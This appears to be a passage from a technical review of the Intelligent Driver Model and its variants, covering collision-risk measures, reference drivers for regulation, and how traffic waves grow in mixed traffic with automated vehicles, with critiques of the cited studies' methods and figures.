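*Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* objects to cutting off impossible values after the calculation, as widely used simulators such as SUMO and Aimsun do. The simulated traffic may then no longer correspond to any version of the model, and proven results about the IDM need not hold for it. The paper instead offers several variants of the acceleration formula that prevent negative speeds, and proves that each has a well-defined solution. These variants do not limit how hard the car brakes. In a second part under the same title, Jin (2025) addresses braking with a new model that has few parameters and is meant to be both provably safe and similar to human driving.

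Treiber and Kesting's own model for adaptive cruise control reduces the IDM's overreaction. It first calculates the acceleration that would just avoid a crash if both cars kept their current accelerations. If the improved version of the IDM would brake harder than that, the model replaces most of the excess with an amount that cannot exceed b. For the car that cut in 10 m ahead at the same speed, the braking drops from about 12 m/s² to 1.6 m/s². In this model b does limit braking, but only the part beyond what the situation requires, so the model still makes an emergency stop if the car in front brakes hard.

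Yao and Luo (2026) object that the IDM leaves too much room, so in *SEIDM* they multiply its braking term by a risk factor raised to a power r. The factor is essentially the larger of two ratios. The first is 2.7 seconds divided by the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), and the second is T divided by the current time gap. When both ratios are below 1, the car brakes less than an IDM car and follows more closely, and when either exceeds 1, it brakes harder. With r = 0, the model is the plain IDM.

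Yao and Luo tested the model in the CARLA driving simulator with b = 2 m/s², a one-second reaction time and r = 0.6.

| Measure | IDM | SEIDM |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gap at 95 km/h (m) | 102.67 | 83.64 |
| Time for the traffic to settle (s) | 2,472 | 1,480 |
| Vehicles per hour | 925 | 1,136 |
| Peak braking in an emergency (m/s²) | 4.05 | 4.79 |
| Gap after the emergency (m) | 17.96 | 17.45 |

They conclude that SEIDM raises efficiency without sacrificing safety. The efficiency gain is real, but it comes from a special case in which the cars travelled at 95 km/h with a desired speed of 100 km/h. Under these conditions, the IDM's steady gap is far longer than s0 + vT. The steady-state formula gives 102.7 m for these parameters, which is exactly the gap the simulation produced. Treiber and Kesting's improved IDM would leave 44 m at that speed without a risk factor. At 50 km/h, the gaps of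 the two models in the table would differ by less than a metre.

The safety result is weaker. The emergency began with time gaps of 3.9 seconds for the IDM and 3.2 seconds for SEIDM, about twice the T of 1.6 seconds, so the test was not very demanding for either model. The gaps after the emergency match what the two formulas give for steady driving at just under 10 m/s, so they probably show where the cars settled after the leader slowed down, not how close they came. The peak braking is more informative. It was twice b even for the plain IDM, rose by 18% with SEIDM, and reached 5.32 m/s² when Yao and Luo raised r to 1. Starting both models from the same time gap of 1.6 seconds would be a harder and fairer test.

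## From a following gap to collision risk

The fitted parameters describe ordinary driving, in which crashes are very rare. Researchers estimate how close that driving comes to a crash by computing surrogate safety measures from recorded gaps and speeds. Near misses happen far more often than collisions, so a few hours of data can be enough to compare groups of vehicles. But every measure leaves out some kinds of danger, and none can be calculated from T or b alone.

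### Time to collision and required deceleration

The time to collision (TTC) is the time until the follower hits the leader if both keep their present speeds:

TTC = s / Δv, for Δv > 0.

If the follower is not closing in, there is no collision course and the TTC counts as infinite.

The deceleration required to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that brings the follower down to the leader's speed just as the gap runs out. Relative to the leader, the follower has to lose the speed Δv within the distance s. Braking at a constant rate d takes a distance of Δv²/(2d), and setting this equal to s gives

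DRAC = Δv² / (2s), for Δv > 0,

and zero otherwise. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) gives the formula in this form. Combining the two definitions gives DRAC = Δv/(2 × TTC), so the same TTC calls for harder braking when the closing speed is higher.

| Situation | Follower's speed (m/s) | Leader's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | TTC (s) | DRAC (m/s²) |
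|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling up in a queue | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Coming up on a slow truck | 30 | 15 | 30 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Tailgating on a motorway | 30 | 30 | 5 | None | 0 |

TTC does not distinguish the queue from the truck, although one needs a touch of the brakes and the other nearly an emergency stop. DRAC does, but neither measure detects the risk from the tailgater, because both assume that the leader will keep its speed. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of assumption as mostly invalid in real traffic.

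Time to collision (TTC) can't be computed for much real driving because it is defined only when the gap is shrinking. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) examined 706 cases in which a human driver moved into the lane in front of a Waymo car. The median gap was 7.6 m, compared with 9.6 m for cut-ins in front of other human drivers. In 91% of the Waymo cases the gap was not shrinking, so TTC was undefined. The other 61 had a median TTC of 10.2 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for cut-ins in front of human drivers, so the Waymo cut-ins look safer by TTC despite their shorter gaps.

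A safety comparison also needs a threshold below which a TTC counts as dangerous, and the choice can decide the result. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that electric cars spent 0.0032% of their time below a TTC of 1 second and combustion cars 0.0228%, about seven times as much. At a threshold of 3 seconds, the combustion cars were slightly safer. Thresholds in use range from 1 to 3 seconds, according to *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023), which uses 0.75 seconds for connected automated vehicles and 1.5 seconds for human-driven ones. A TTC of 1 second then counts as dangerous only if a person is driving. Automated vehicles may well react faster, but using a lower threshold for them assumes part of the advantage that the comparison is meant to measure.

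### The gap needed behind a braking leader

The tailgater's danger appears once the calculation lets the leader brake. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed v and the leader brakes to a stop at a rate d_l. The leader covers v²/(2d_l) before it stops. The follower covers vτ during the reaction time τ and then v²/(2d_f) while braking at its own rate d_f. The follower stops in time if the gap is at least

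vτ + v²/(2d_f) − v²/(2d_l).

If both vehicles brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel, and the driver needs only the distance covered while reacting. With a reaction time of 1 second, a leader braking at 8 m/s² and a follower braking at 6 m/s², the tailgater in the table needs a gap of 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 m but has 5 m.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving, uses a stricter version. It assumes the worst case, in which the follower is still accelerating while it reacts (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*). At 20 m/s with a 1-second response, an acceleration of 1 m/s² adds about 4 m to the required gap.

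They also found a type of crash that the formula misses. The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, but a follower with better brakes can hit the leader while both are still moving. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the leader brakes at 4 m/s², and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² after 1 second. The formula gives 20 + 25 − 50 = −5 m, which would mean that any gap is safe. But the follower comes 2 m closer during the reaction time and another 2 m closer before its speed drops to the leader's. A follower 3 m behind would therefore crash, although the formula puts its stopping point well behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases, for example when a car with good brakes follows a heavy truck.

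### An emergency at 20 m/s

The freeway fits by Beigi and colleagues imply a steady gap of 37.8 m at 20 m/s for the average human-driven car and 39.7 m for the average automated car. Whether either gap is long enough to avoid a collision depends on the following car's reaction time and braking. For a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives the following margins, where a negative value means a collision.

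| Follower's braking (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Gap needed (m) | Margin, human-driven car (m) | Margin, automated car (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 28.3 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 38.3 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 35.0 | +2.8 | +4.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 45.0 | −7.2 | −5.3 |

The automated car's gap is 1.9 m longer, which prevents a crash only in the second row, where the human-driven car hits the standing leader at about 9 km/h. In the last row both crash, the human-driven car at roughly 31 km/h and the automated car at roughly 26 km/h. At this speed, an extra half second of reaction time adds 10 m to the stopping distance, and braking at 5 instead of 6 m/s² adds 6.7 m. The automated car's longer gap makes up for only about 0.1 seconds of extra reaction time.

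The IDM contains neither quantity, so all of these cars would stop in time in a simulation with the plain model. Fitting the model to recordings of normal traffic cannot provide either quantity, because these recordings rarely include an emergency stop.

Measured response times are a poor substitute because the averages from the Waymo clips describe everyday changes of speed and include any deliberate delay. For adaptive cruise control, Hu and colleagues cite observable response times of 1.3 to 2.5 seconds. If the automated cars in the freeway study had such a system and could brake at no more than about 5 m/s², the bound in the cruise-control standard, they would need a gap of 41 to 65 m, so their 39.7 m gap would be too short without help from the driver or automatic emergency braking.

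Braking capacity is hard to know even for a single car. Koopman and colleagues include hot or wet brakes, cold or worn tyres, slopes and bends in their list of things that reduce it. A leader may also brake harder than expected, for example because it has better tyres. A slippery road that halved both braking rates in the first row would raise the required gap from 28.3 to 36.7 m.

Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, tested how braking limits affect the safety of the IDM. They simulated three followers with the same T of 2 seconds and the same a, b and s0, but capped their braking at 3, 5 and 7 m/s². The leader always braked at 5 m/s². They searched many combinations of starting speeds and distances for the region from which the follower almost never crashed. All three followers crashed from some starting points, and the safe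 region was larger for followers with stronger brakes. A fit to everyday driving would give nearly the same parameters for all three.

They also simulated a cruise control with emergency braking modelled on a 2011 Volvo. Its safe region was larger than that of the IDM with the weakest brakes at short distances, but smaller at long distances, because the controller sped up when there was plenty of room and could then arrive too fast. So which of the two is safer depends on the distances that occur in traffic.

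Their last test was of Openpilot, a commercially available driver-assistance system, in a driving simulator at distances of up to 30 m. It hit a stationary vehicle in nearly every run when it started at 4.5 m/s or more. The developer says the system is not designed for emergencies. As with the Audi's cruise control, an IDM fitted to Openpilot in flowing traffic would not show this weakness.

### Time to collision behind and in front of Waymo cars

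Hu and colleagues applied TTC and DRAC to their Waymo clips. They set the thresholds at 2 seconds for TTC and 3.35 m/s² for DRAC, then repeated the analysis with TTC thresholds of 1 and 4 seconds and DRAC thresholds of 2 and 4 m/s². For TTC, they left out data at speeds below 1 m/s.

| Pair type | TTC below 2 s | DRAC above 3.35 m/s² | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV–HV | 0% | 0.026% | 0% |
| HV–AV | Nearly 10% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
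| HV–HV | Between the other two | Between the other two | 0.19% |

The order was the same at the other thresholds. Hu and colleagues conclude that the Waymo cars drive far more safely than people do, and that people drive more dangerously behind a Waymo car than behind a human-driven one.

The paper prints the DRAC formula as Δv²/s, omitting the 2 that belongs in the denominator. If Hu and colleagues calculated with the printed formula, every value is twice as high as it should be, and their thresholds of 2, 3.35 and 4 m/s² correspond to actual braking of 1, 1.7 and 2 m/s². The middle threshold would then be about equal to the default comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s², and much of what they count as dangerous would be normal braking. If the 2 is missing only in print, the thresholds are correct. The ranking of the pair types at an actual 2 m/s² holds in both cases, because that value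 corresponds to either their lowest or their highest threshold, and the order was the same at both.

People behind Waymo cars had a short TTC in nearly 10% of cases, but TTC and DRAC were both past their thresholds in only 0.28%. So in roughly 97% of the cases with a short TTC, the follower needed to brake at less than 3.35 m/s², or less than 1.7 m/s² if the calculation used the printed formula. Most of these cases probably come from slow traffic, where a short gap produces a short TTC even at walking speed.

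The standstill gaps may be enough to explain the ranking. A driver who brakes at a steady 1.5 m/s² and stops g metres behind a standing car reaches a minimum TTC of √(2g/1.5) seconds. The average fitted minimum gaps were about 2.2 m for HV–AV, 3.3 m for HV–HV and 5.2 m for AV–HV, which give minimum TTCs of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.6 seconds. Only the drivers behind Waymo cars would fall below the 2-second threshold, and they would do so in every such stop, despite braking no later or harder than the others. Stopping a metre closer leaves less room for error, but any resulting crash would be a low-speed bump.

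The samples are also small. The 196 AV–HV clips last 20 seconds each, so they contain at most 65 minutes of driving, and 0.026% of that is about one second. The 0.28% for HV–AV pairs is about 15 seconds, and the 0.19% for HV–HV pairs is about 39 seconds, which may come from a handful of drivers. Hu and colleagues report very small p-values for the differences between distributions. But values a tenth of a second apart in the same clip are almost the same observation, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

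Data processing may have removed some of the dangerous moments. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's motion data with driverless robotaxis they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in January 2023. The robotaxis' behaviour fell outside the range in the Waymo data, which contained too few short headways and abrupt decelerations. One possible reason is that Waymo smooths each trajectory using later as well as earlier measurements, which can make a sudden stop look more gradual. The researchers acknowledge that software updates since the data were collected and differences between cities could also explain part of the mismatch. The finding may not fully apply to Hu and colleagues, who used a sister data set in which people labelled the vehicles by hand, though they also smoothed their data.

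The evidence that Waymo cars rarely got close to the vehicle in front remains fairly good, because it agrees with the long gaps they kept at every speed, but there is only weak evidence that people endanger themselves when following Waymo cars.

### How often drivers keep the IDM's desired gap

TTC and DRAC do not account for how soon or how firmly a driver can brake, so two drivers with the same TTC may face different risks. Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model*, therefore use the IDM's desired gap s* as the safety limit. They fit the model to a driver and compute s* at every instant from the recorded speed and closing speed. The driver complies if the actual gap is at least s*, the time gap is at least the fitted T, and the speed is no higher than the fitted v0. The compliance score is the share of time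 steps that meet all three conditions.

They applied it to 3,395 following episodes that two drones filmed over a Dutch motorway, and to 136 from a driving simulator with 35 participants. They fitted both the IDM and the IDM+, the variant that Reddy and colleagues also used.

| Model and fit | Median compliance, drones | Median compliance, simulator |
|---|---|---|
| IDM+ | 38% | 50% |
| IDM, fitted to the gap | 55 to 58% | 65% |
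| IDM, fitted to the gap and the desired gap | About 90% | About 90% |

The recorded drivers are the same in every row, so the differences come from the model and the fitting method. Adjenughwure and colleagues suggest simulating safer drivers with the IDM and less safe ones with the IDM+, but the models' different steady gaps are a simpler explanation for the difference between these two. In steady traffic below the desired speed, an IDM+ car settles at s*, so if its gap fluctuates around that value, it will be below s* about half the time. The plain IDM settles further back. At 25 m/s with v0 = 30 m/s, its steady gap is 39% longer than s*, so the gap can vary a good deal before it counts as a violation.

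The last row comes from their method for enforcing the desired gap during calibration. The objective function is the equally weighted sum of two relative errors, the usual one between the simulated and recorded gaps and a second one between the values of s* computed from the simulated and recorded speeds. This raised the median compliance to about 90%, and the fitted b reached 6 m/s², the upper limit of the search range. Adjenughwure and colleagues interpret this to mean that people's gaps are safe only if they can brake very hard, and that drivers either accept some risk or overestimate their abilities.

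The result may have a less dramatic explanation in the fitting objective. Neither part of the objective compares the recorded gap with the desired gap, s*. The added part rewards agreement between two versions of s*, and the easiest way to make them agree is to shrink the term in which the closing speeds differ. That term is vΔv/(2√(ab)), so the search raises a and b. At 25 m/s with a closing speed of 2 m/s and a = 1 m/s², increasing b from 1.5 to 6 m/s² cuts the term from 20.4 to 10.2 m. The drivers keep the same distance, but the desired gap they have to meet is about 10 m shorter.

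The boundary value of b also does not measure braking capability, because braking in the IDM can exceed b. The stopping-distance formula includes a braking capability, d_f, which calibrating the IDM does not estimate.

The fits are also in doubt because the errors in the gap were slightly smaller with the combined objective than with the gap alone. If fitting to the gap alone had found the smallest possible errors, adding a second objective could not have reduced them. That fit therefore probably stopped short of the optimum for at least some drivers, so its compliance scores for them rest on the wrong parameters.

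Adjenughwure and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the fitted parameters being the driver's true ones, and that it is strict, because a gap one centimetre too short counts as much as one ten metres too short. The range from 38% to 90% is best read as the spread that modelling choices produce for one group of drivers. The stopping-distance formula supports their suggestion that automated cars should keep human-like gaps and brake better than people do. At 20 m/s, with a 1-second reaction time and a leader braking at 8 m/s², a follower that also brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of 20 m, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 28.3 m.

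### The IDM+ as a reference driver

Regulators can use a simulated driver with a reaction time and limited braking to determine which collisions are preventable. In 2021 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving within a lane. Under these rules, such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The rules base preventability on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, so that driver's reaction time and braking limits need numerical values.

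de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, chose the IDM+ with the parameters that Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, except for a shorter T of 1.2 seconds. Because the model would otherwise never crash, they added a reaction time that varies at random around a mean of 0.92 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. They capped braking at 6 m/s² and let the driver ignore anything more than 150 m away.

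The situations to be simulated came from 63 hours of driving in the Netherlands, in which 20 experienced drivers drove one instrumented car around a 50 km route. De Gelder and Op den Camp extracted 1,300 cases of a leader slowing down, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle, and estimated how often each combination of speeds, gaps and decelerations occurs. A situation counts as foreseeable if its values lie within a range that traffic falls outside only rarely, for example once in 100 hours.

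That limit is uncertain. One statistical method gave 5.4 m/s² for the leader's average deceleration, and another gave 3.4 m/s². A leader that brakes steadily at 8 m/s², as in the emergency above, would be unforeseeable under both. De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that a system used on many roads needs a much stricter threshold than once in 100 hours, and that 63 hours of data are not enough to set one.

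They then simulated the reference driver in 10,000 random situations of each type. Because collisions were rare, they also used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. The last column of the table gives the resulting estimate multiplied by how often the situation occurs.

| Situation | Cases per hour | Collisions in 10,000 random runs | Collision probability with importance sampling | Collisions per 1,000 hours |
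|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader slows down | 20.6 | 9 | 0.00078 | 16 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 24 | 0.0021 | 10 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0 | 0.0000026 | 0.01 |

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that importance sampling can miss a whole type of dangerous situation and underestimate the risk without any warning sign. In the first two rows, the random runs give similar probabilities, which is reassuring. For the approaches, there is no collision to compare with, and the uncertainty de Gelder and Op den Camp report is almost as large as the estimate.

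The total of about 26 collisions per 1,000 hours is unrealistically high for a skilled and attentive driver. At that rate, a person who drove for an hour a day would crash about nine times a year. Either the estimated distributions contain too many extreme situations or the reference driver is worse than a real one. An automated vehicle could therefore crash less often than the reference driver and still be dangerous.

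One of their examples suggests that the driver model is at least part of the problem. A leader slows from 30 to 4.5 m/s at an average of 5 m/s², and the reference driver crashes in more than half of the simulations, so the collision counts as unpreventable. At 30 m/s this driver starts at least 38 m behind. Someone who braked at 6 m/s² after 0.92 seconds would lose only about 13 m of that gap. The IDM+ brakes in proportion to the perceived situation, and the closing speed is small at first, so by a rough calculation it reaches full braking about a second and a half later than that person would. Real drivers may also build up their braking gradually, since they don't know at first how hard a leader will brake, though perhaps not in this way.

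De Gelder and Op den Camp stress that the results depend strongly on the driver model, and that evidence is still needed to show the model is realistic. They describe two ways a regulator could use it. The regulator can compare an automated vehicle's collision probability with the reference driver's across all situations of one type, which allows the vehicle to fail in situations that a person would handle if it does better in others. Or the regulator can require the vehicle to avoid every collision that the reference driver would avoid. This second rule is closer to what people expect, but it could delay vehicles that would make the roads safer overall. Under either rule, the assumed reaction time and braking cap affect which vehicles pass, and neither number comes from fitting the model to trajectories.

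## Whether automated vehicles lower collision risk in mixed traffic

The usual argument that automated vehicles make mixed traffic safer has five premises:

1. AVs keep longer gaps than the drivers they replace.
2. Longer gaps lower the risk of a collision.
3. People do not close in when they follow an AV.
4. Speed disturbances do not grow as they pass back along a line of mixed vehicles.
5. A model fitted to ordinary driving can predict rare crashes.

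Driverless Waymo cars keep longer gaps than people in slow city traffic, but on freeways, where most recorded AVs use driver assistance, the difference is small or depends on the cruise-control setting. A longer gap lowers risk only if the AV reacts and brakes about as well as the driver it replaces. People stop about a metre closer to an AV than to a human-driven car, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also follow AVs more closely while moving. The last two premises need a longer discussion because they cannot be settled with recordings of single pairs of vehicles, which contain neither long lines of traffic nor crashes.

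### How a disturbance grows along a line

A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. Each follower multiplies the disturbance by a factor called its gain. If the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s around its average and every follower has a gain of 1.05, the swing grows to 1.6 m/s after 10 followers, 2.7 m/s after 20 and 7.0 m/s after 40. With a gain of 0.95, it shrinks to 0.13 m/s after 40.

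A follower enlarges a swing when it responds too weakly or too late. The gap shrinks while the leader slows down, and the follower then has to drive more slowly than the leader did to restore it. For small disturbances, Lyu and colleagues calculate an IDM driver's gain as

G(ω) = |f_s − iω f_Δv| / |f_s − ω² − iω(f_v + f_Δv)|

where ω is 2π divided by the period of the disturbance and i is the imaginary unit. The quantities f_s, f_v and f_Δv are the changes in the IDM's acceleration per unit of gap, speed and closing speed, starting from steady following.

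A driver with T = 1.5 s, s0 = 2 m, v0 = 30 m/s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s² who follows at 10 m/s has f_s = 0.115 s⁻², f_v = −0.179 s⁻¹ and f_Δv = −0.474 s⁻¹. The gain peaks at 1.006, for disturbances that repeat about every 55 seconds. An increase of 0.6% per car is small, but 99 such followers turn a swing of 1 m/s into 1.9 m/s. Quick disturbances die out. One that repeats every 6 seconds has a gain of 0.43, so each car reduces it by more than half. At 20 m/s the same driver damps disturbances of every period.

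The result is very sensitive to the parameters. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time for a line of identical drivers at 10 m/s.

| Parameters | Largest gain per follower | Swing of the 100th car, for a 1 m/s swing of the first (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5 s, a = 1.0 m/s² | 1.006 | 1.9 |
| T = 1.2 s | 1.011 | 3.1 |
| T = 1.8 s | 1.003 | 1.3 |
| a = 0.8 m/s² | 1.019 | 6.6 |
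| a = 1.2 m/s² | 1.0003 | 1.03 |

A longer desired time gap makes a line of vehicles more stable, but the maximum acceleration a has an even larger effect. If the true value of a is 1.0 m/s², a fitting error of 0.2 m/s² would be modest for a short recording. Yet a simulated line barely disturbs traffic with a fitted value of 1.2 m/s² and amplifies a disturbance almost sevenfold with a value of 0.8 m/s².

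### Speed, share of AVs and clustering

Lyu and colleagues made this calculation for lines of 100 vehicles with varied drivers. They used their neural network to draw each follower's parameters based on its pair type and speed, then multiplied the gains. For each mix of vehicles, they generated 100 random lines and reported the 95th percentile of the amplification, which only 5% of the lines exceed.

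They varied the penetration rate, which is the share of automated vehicles (AVs), and the clustering intensity, which describes the order of the vehicles. At a clustering intensity of zero, the order is random. At positive values, vehicles of the same type tend to follow each other, and at negative values the types tend to alternate. If half the vehicles are automated, 25% of the pairs of consecutive vehicles are AV–AV in a random order, and 40% are at a clustering intensity of 0.6.

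| Speed (m/s) | Highest 95th-percentile amplification | Average gain per follower that this implies | Followers that amplify some disturbance | Shortest period that typically grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 3.5 | 1.013 | 57 to 67% | About 1 minute |
| 20 | About 1.4 | 1.003 | 27 to 53% | About 10 minutes |
| 30 | Below 1.05 | Below 1.0005 | 14 to 24% | About 26 minutes |

The percentages of amplifying followers are ranges across the four pair types. At 10 and 20 m/s, amplification was strongest in lines with many AVs in clusters. At 30 m/s, the number and arrangement of AVs hardly affected it.

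Lyu and colleagues also simulated traffic on a ring road. With parameters for 20 or 30 m/s, mixes with many clustered AVs reached a higher peak flow, but their flow fell more sharply once density rose past the point of peak flow. Bands of slow vehicles then formed and travelled backwards through the traffic. At 20 m/s, these bands were more continuous with 80% AVs in clusters than with 20% AVs in an alternating order. This comparison uses one simulated run per mix, and the density differed between runs.

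Clustering changes the calculated amplification from the first car to the last only because it replaces AV–HV and HV–AV pairs with AV–AV and HV–HV pairs, which have different fitted parameters. The order of the pairs has no effect, because the total amplification is the product of the amplifications at each pair. Since the AV–AV pairs are probably nearly all cars with adaptive cruise control, part of the apparent effect of clustering may be a difference between driver assistance and driverless software.

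The fitted values of a are also poorly determined, because four seconds of driving often include no strong acceleration. They averaged 0.38 m/s² for AV–AV pairs, 0.58 for AV–HV, 0.82 for HV–HV and 1.43 for HV–AV. A low a makes a line of vehicles less stable, which fits the finding that AV followers amplify more often at 20 and 30 m/s. The direction of the speed effect is more trustworthy than the figure of 3.5, since Lyu and colleagues cite field studies in which traffic waves also grow mainly at low speed.

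### Measurements on real vehicles

Hu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about Waymo cars. They applied a stability criterion to the IDM parameters of each recorded pair and found that Waymo cars behind human drivers were string unstable less often than human followers. They attribute this mostly to the longer desired time gap T, which has the same effect in the table of identical drivers. The criterion tests whether a small, very slow disturbance would grow, but not by how much. They also calculated the result from fits to single pairs and did not observe a line of vehicles.

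Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, measured lines of real cars on a test track in China. They programmed six AVs to keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds and spread them among human-driven cars behind a leader driving at a constant 20 or 30 km/h. For comparison, people drove all the cars in the same order. The table shows how much the line's average speed fluctuated (its standard deviation).

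| Vehicles | AV share of followers | At 20 km/h: people only, with AVs (km/h) | At 30 km/h: people only, with AVs (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 1.62, 0.42 | 1.80, 0.56 |
| 13 | 50% | 1.09, 1.04 | 1.49, 1.12 |
| 20 | 32% | 1.12, 1.10 | 2.31, 1.12 |

The AVs clearly reduced speed oscillations in the line of 10 vehicles. Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how the oscillations grew in the longer lines, although in the line of 20 the average speed fluctuated half as much with AVs at 30 km/h. That difference could be due to chance, because only two runs at that speed had no AVs. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the share of AVs from that of line length, because there were always six AVs. The line of 10 took up more road with AVs, measuring 164 m at 30 km/h compared with 129 m without them.

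Zheng and colleagues review tests of lines of four to eleven vehicles in which one car after another used commercial cruise control, and most found the lines string unstable. In one test of seven cars with Level 2 automation on a public freeway, the researchers considered the cars unsuitable for driving in lines of more than three or four. By contrast, a single car with a controller designed to damp traffic waves reduced them among about 20 human-driven cars on a ring track.

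Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, compared a line of 25 human drivers on a straight road in Hefei with a simulation of the same line under commercial cruise control, using parameters that other researchers had fitted to a real system. The human line developed no wave at an average speed of about 39 km/h. The simulated line developed stop-and-go traffic, and its cars spent 36% of the time below 5 km/h, compared with 0.3% for the human drivers. The researchers suggest that people damp waves because they leave disproportionately more room above a certain speed, while cruise control keeps a nearly constant time gap.

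The size of the contrast is not credible. The simulation limited commanded accelerations to 3 m/s², but the reported root-mean-square acceleration was 6.2 m/s² in calm traffic and 8.5 m/s² after a strong disturbance. At 8.5 m/s², the cars would be braking or accelerating about as hard as in an emergency stop almost all the time. People also do not always damp waves. Zheng and colleagues' human drivers amplified them at 20 and 30 km/h.

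These results mostly describe different controllers at different speeds. Waymo's long gaps and a purpose-built controller reduce traffic waves, cruise control with a delayed response enlarges them, and human drivers can do either. Whether AVs stabilise traffic therefore depends on their software, and if a simulation gives all AVs the same IDM parameters, the choice of parameters largely determines the result.

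### How amplification leads to harder braking

A larger speed swing over the same period means harder braking, and for a period of 55 seconds the peak deceleration in m/s² is 0.114 times the size of the swing in m/s. Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 10 m/s, the first car's speed swings by 0.5 m/s, and the line amplifies this by 3.5, the highest value in Lyu and colleagues' results. The last car's speed then swings by 1.75 m/s, and it brakes at up to 0.2 m/s². With the textbook parameters, it closes in on its leader at no more than about 0.33 m/s from a gap of 17 m. Its time to collision therefore stays around 50 seconds, so amplification of this kind is uncomfortable but not dangerous by itself.

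The danger begins when the swing in speed becomes as large as the average speed. A swing of 3 m/s at the front would grow to 10.5 m/s, but a car travelling at 10 m/s can slow by only 10 m/s, so it stops. The small-disturbance formula no longer applies, and drivers further back have to stop behind a stationary car. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower travelling at 10 m/s who reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 12 m. A driver with a time gap of T = 1.5 s has 17 m, but one with T = 0.5 s has 7 m and crashes. Waves therefore raise the risk mainly for drivers who already follow very closely, because they have to react to more stops.

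Sudden braking could also become harder from car to car. If each follower braked 5% harder than the car ahead, braking at 3 m/s² would become 4.9 m/s² after 10 followers and 8.0 m/s² after 20, close to the limit of the tyres. The plain IDM would not normally produce this amplification in following traffic, because it strongly damps quick disturbances. However, it leaves out the delay in real vehicles' responses. Zheng and colleagues estimated that their six AVs took between 0.15 and 0.62 seconds to start carrying out an acceleration command.

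Their simulation of the 20-car line shows how this can end in a crash. To calculate acceleration, the AV controller multiplied the speed difference to the car ahead by 0.3 per second. When they lowered this factor to 0.2 without changing the AVs' time gap, the fifteenth car hit the fourteenth as the line set off. Raising the factor to 1 steadied the line and slightly shortened it, from 252.5 to 247.4 m. Raising the time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds also steadied the line but lengthened it from 251 to 282 m. An AV's response to speed changes can therefore matter as much for the cars behind as its following distance. Lyu and colleagues make the same point in their recommendations to AV developers, for reasons of capacity.

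### Simulations that vary the share of AVs

Inferring crash risk from ordinary driving is the weakest part of the argument. The recordings used to fit the IDM contain few emergencies, if any, so simulated crash counts depend on the reaction delay and braking limit that researchers add to the model.

Most of the simulations in Zheng and colleagues' review vary the share of AVs and report capacity, congestion or travel time. An exception from 1994 estimated that cruise control could reduce accidents by 7.5%. Three simulations used the IDM for the automated vehicles and found more stable traffic or less congestion, and in one of them a 25% share of cruise-control cars eliminated congestion. The tests of commercial cruise control contradict these three simulations. An IDM with well-chosen parameters is a better controller than many of the commercial systems it represents. Beigi and colleagues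 also report that capacity rises with the share of AVs in their freeway simulations, but they do not report the number of conflicts.

Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning*, report a safety benefit even when only 10% of vehicles are connected. The connected cars receive data by radio from vehicles ahead, including those beyond the one directly in front. Up to 24% more platoons formed, accelerations fell by 11% and fuel use by 7%. However, they compare this system with simpler automated systems, so the result does not show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. Today's robotaxis and cruise-control cars also do not generally cooperate in this way.

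A simple calculation shows which quantities such a simulation needs. Let P be the share of AVs, in random order. Suppose an AV has a rear-end risk lower by a fraction r than a human follower's, and a person behind an AV has a risk higher by a fraction k. Relative to traffic without AVs, the total risk is

1 − Pr + P(1 − P)k.

AVs lower the total risk if r is greater than (1 − P)k. With r = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the risk falls by 3.2% when 10% of vehicles are automated and by 20% when half are. People following AVs make up 9% of all pairs in the first case and 25%, the maximum, in the second. Clustering reduces this share but, according to Lyu and colleagues, increases amplification, which the formula leaves out. Fitting the IDM gives neither r nor k, because both depend on how people and AVs behave in emergencies.

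### IDM drivers are smoother than people

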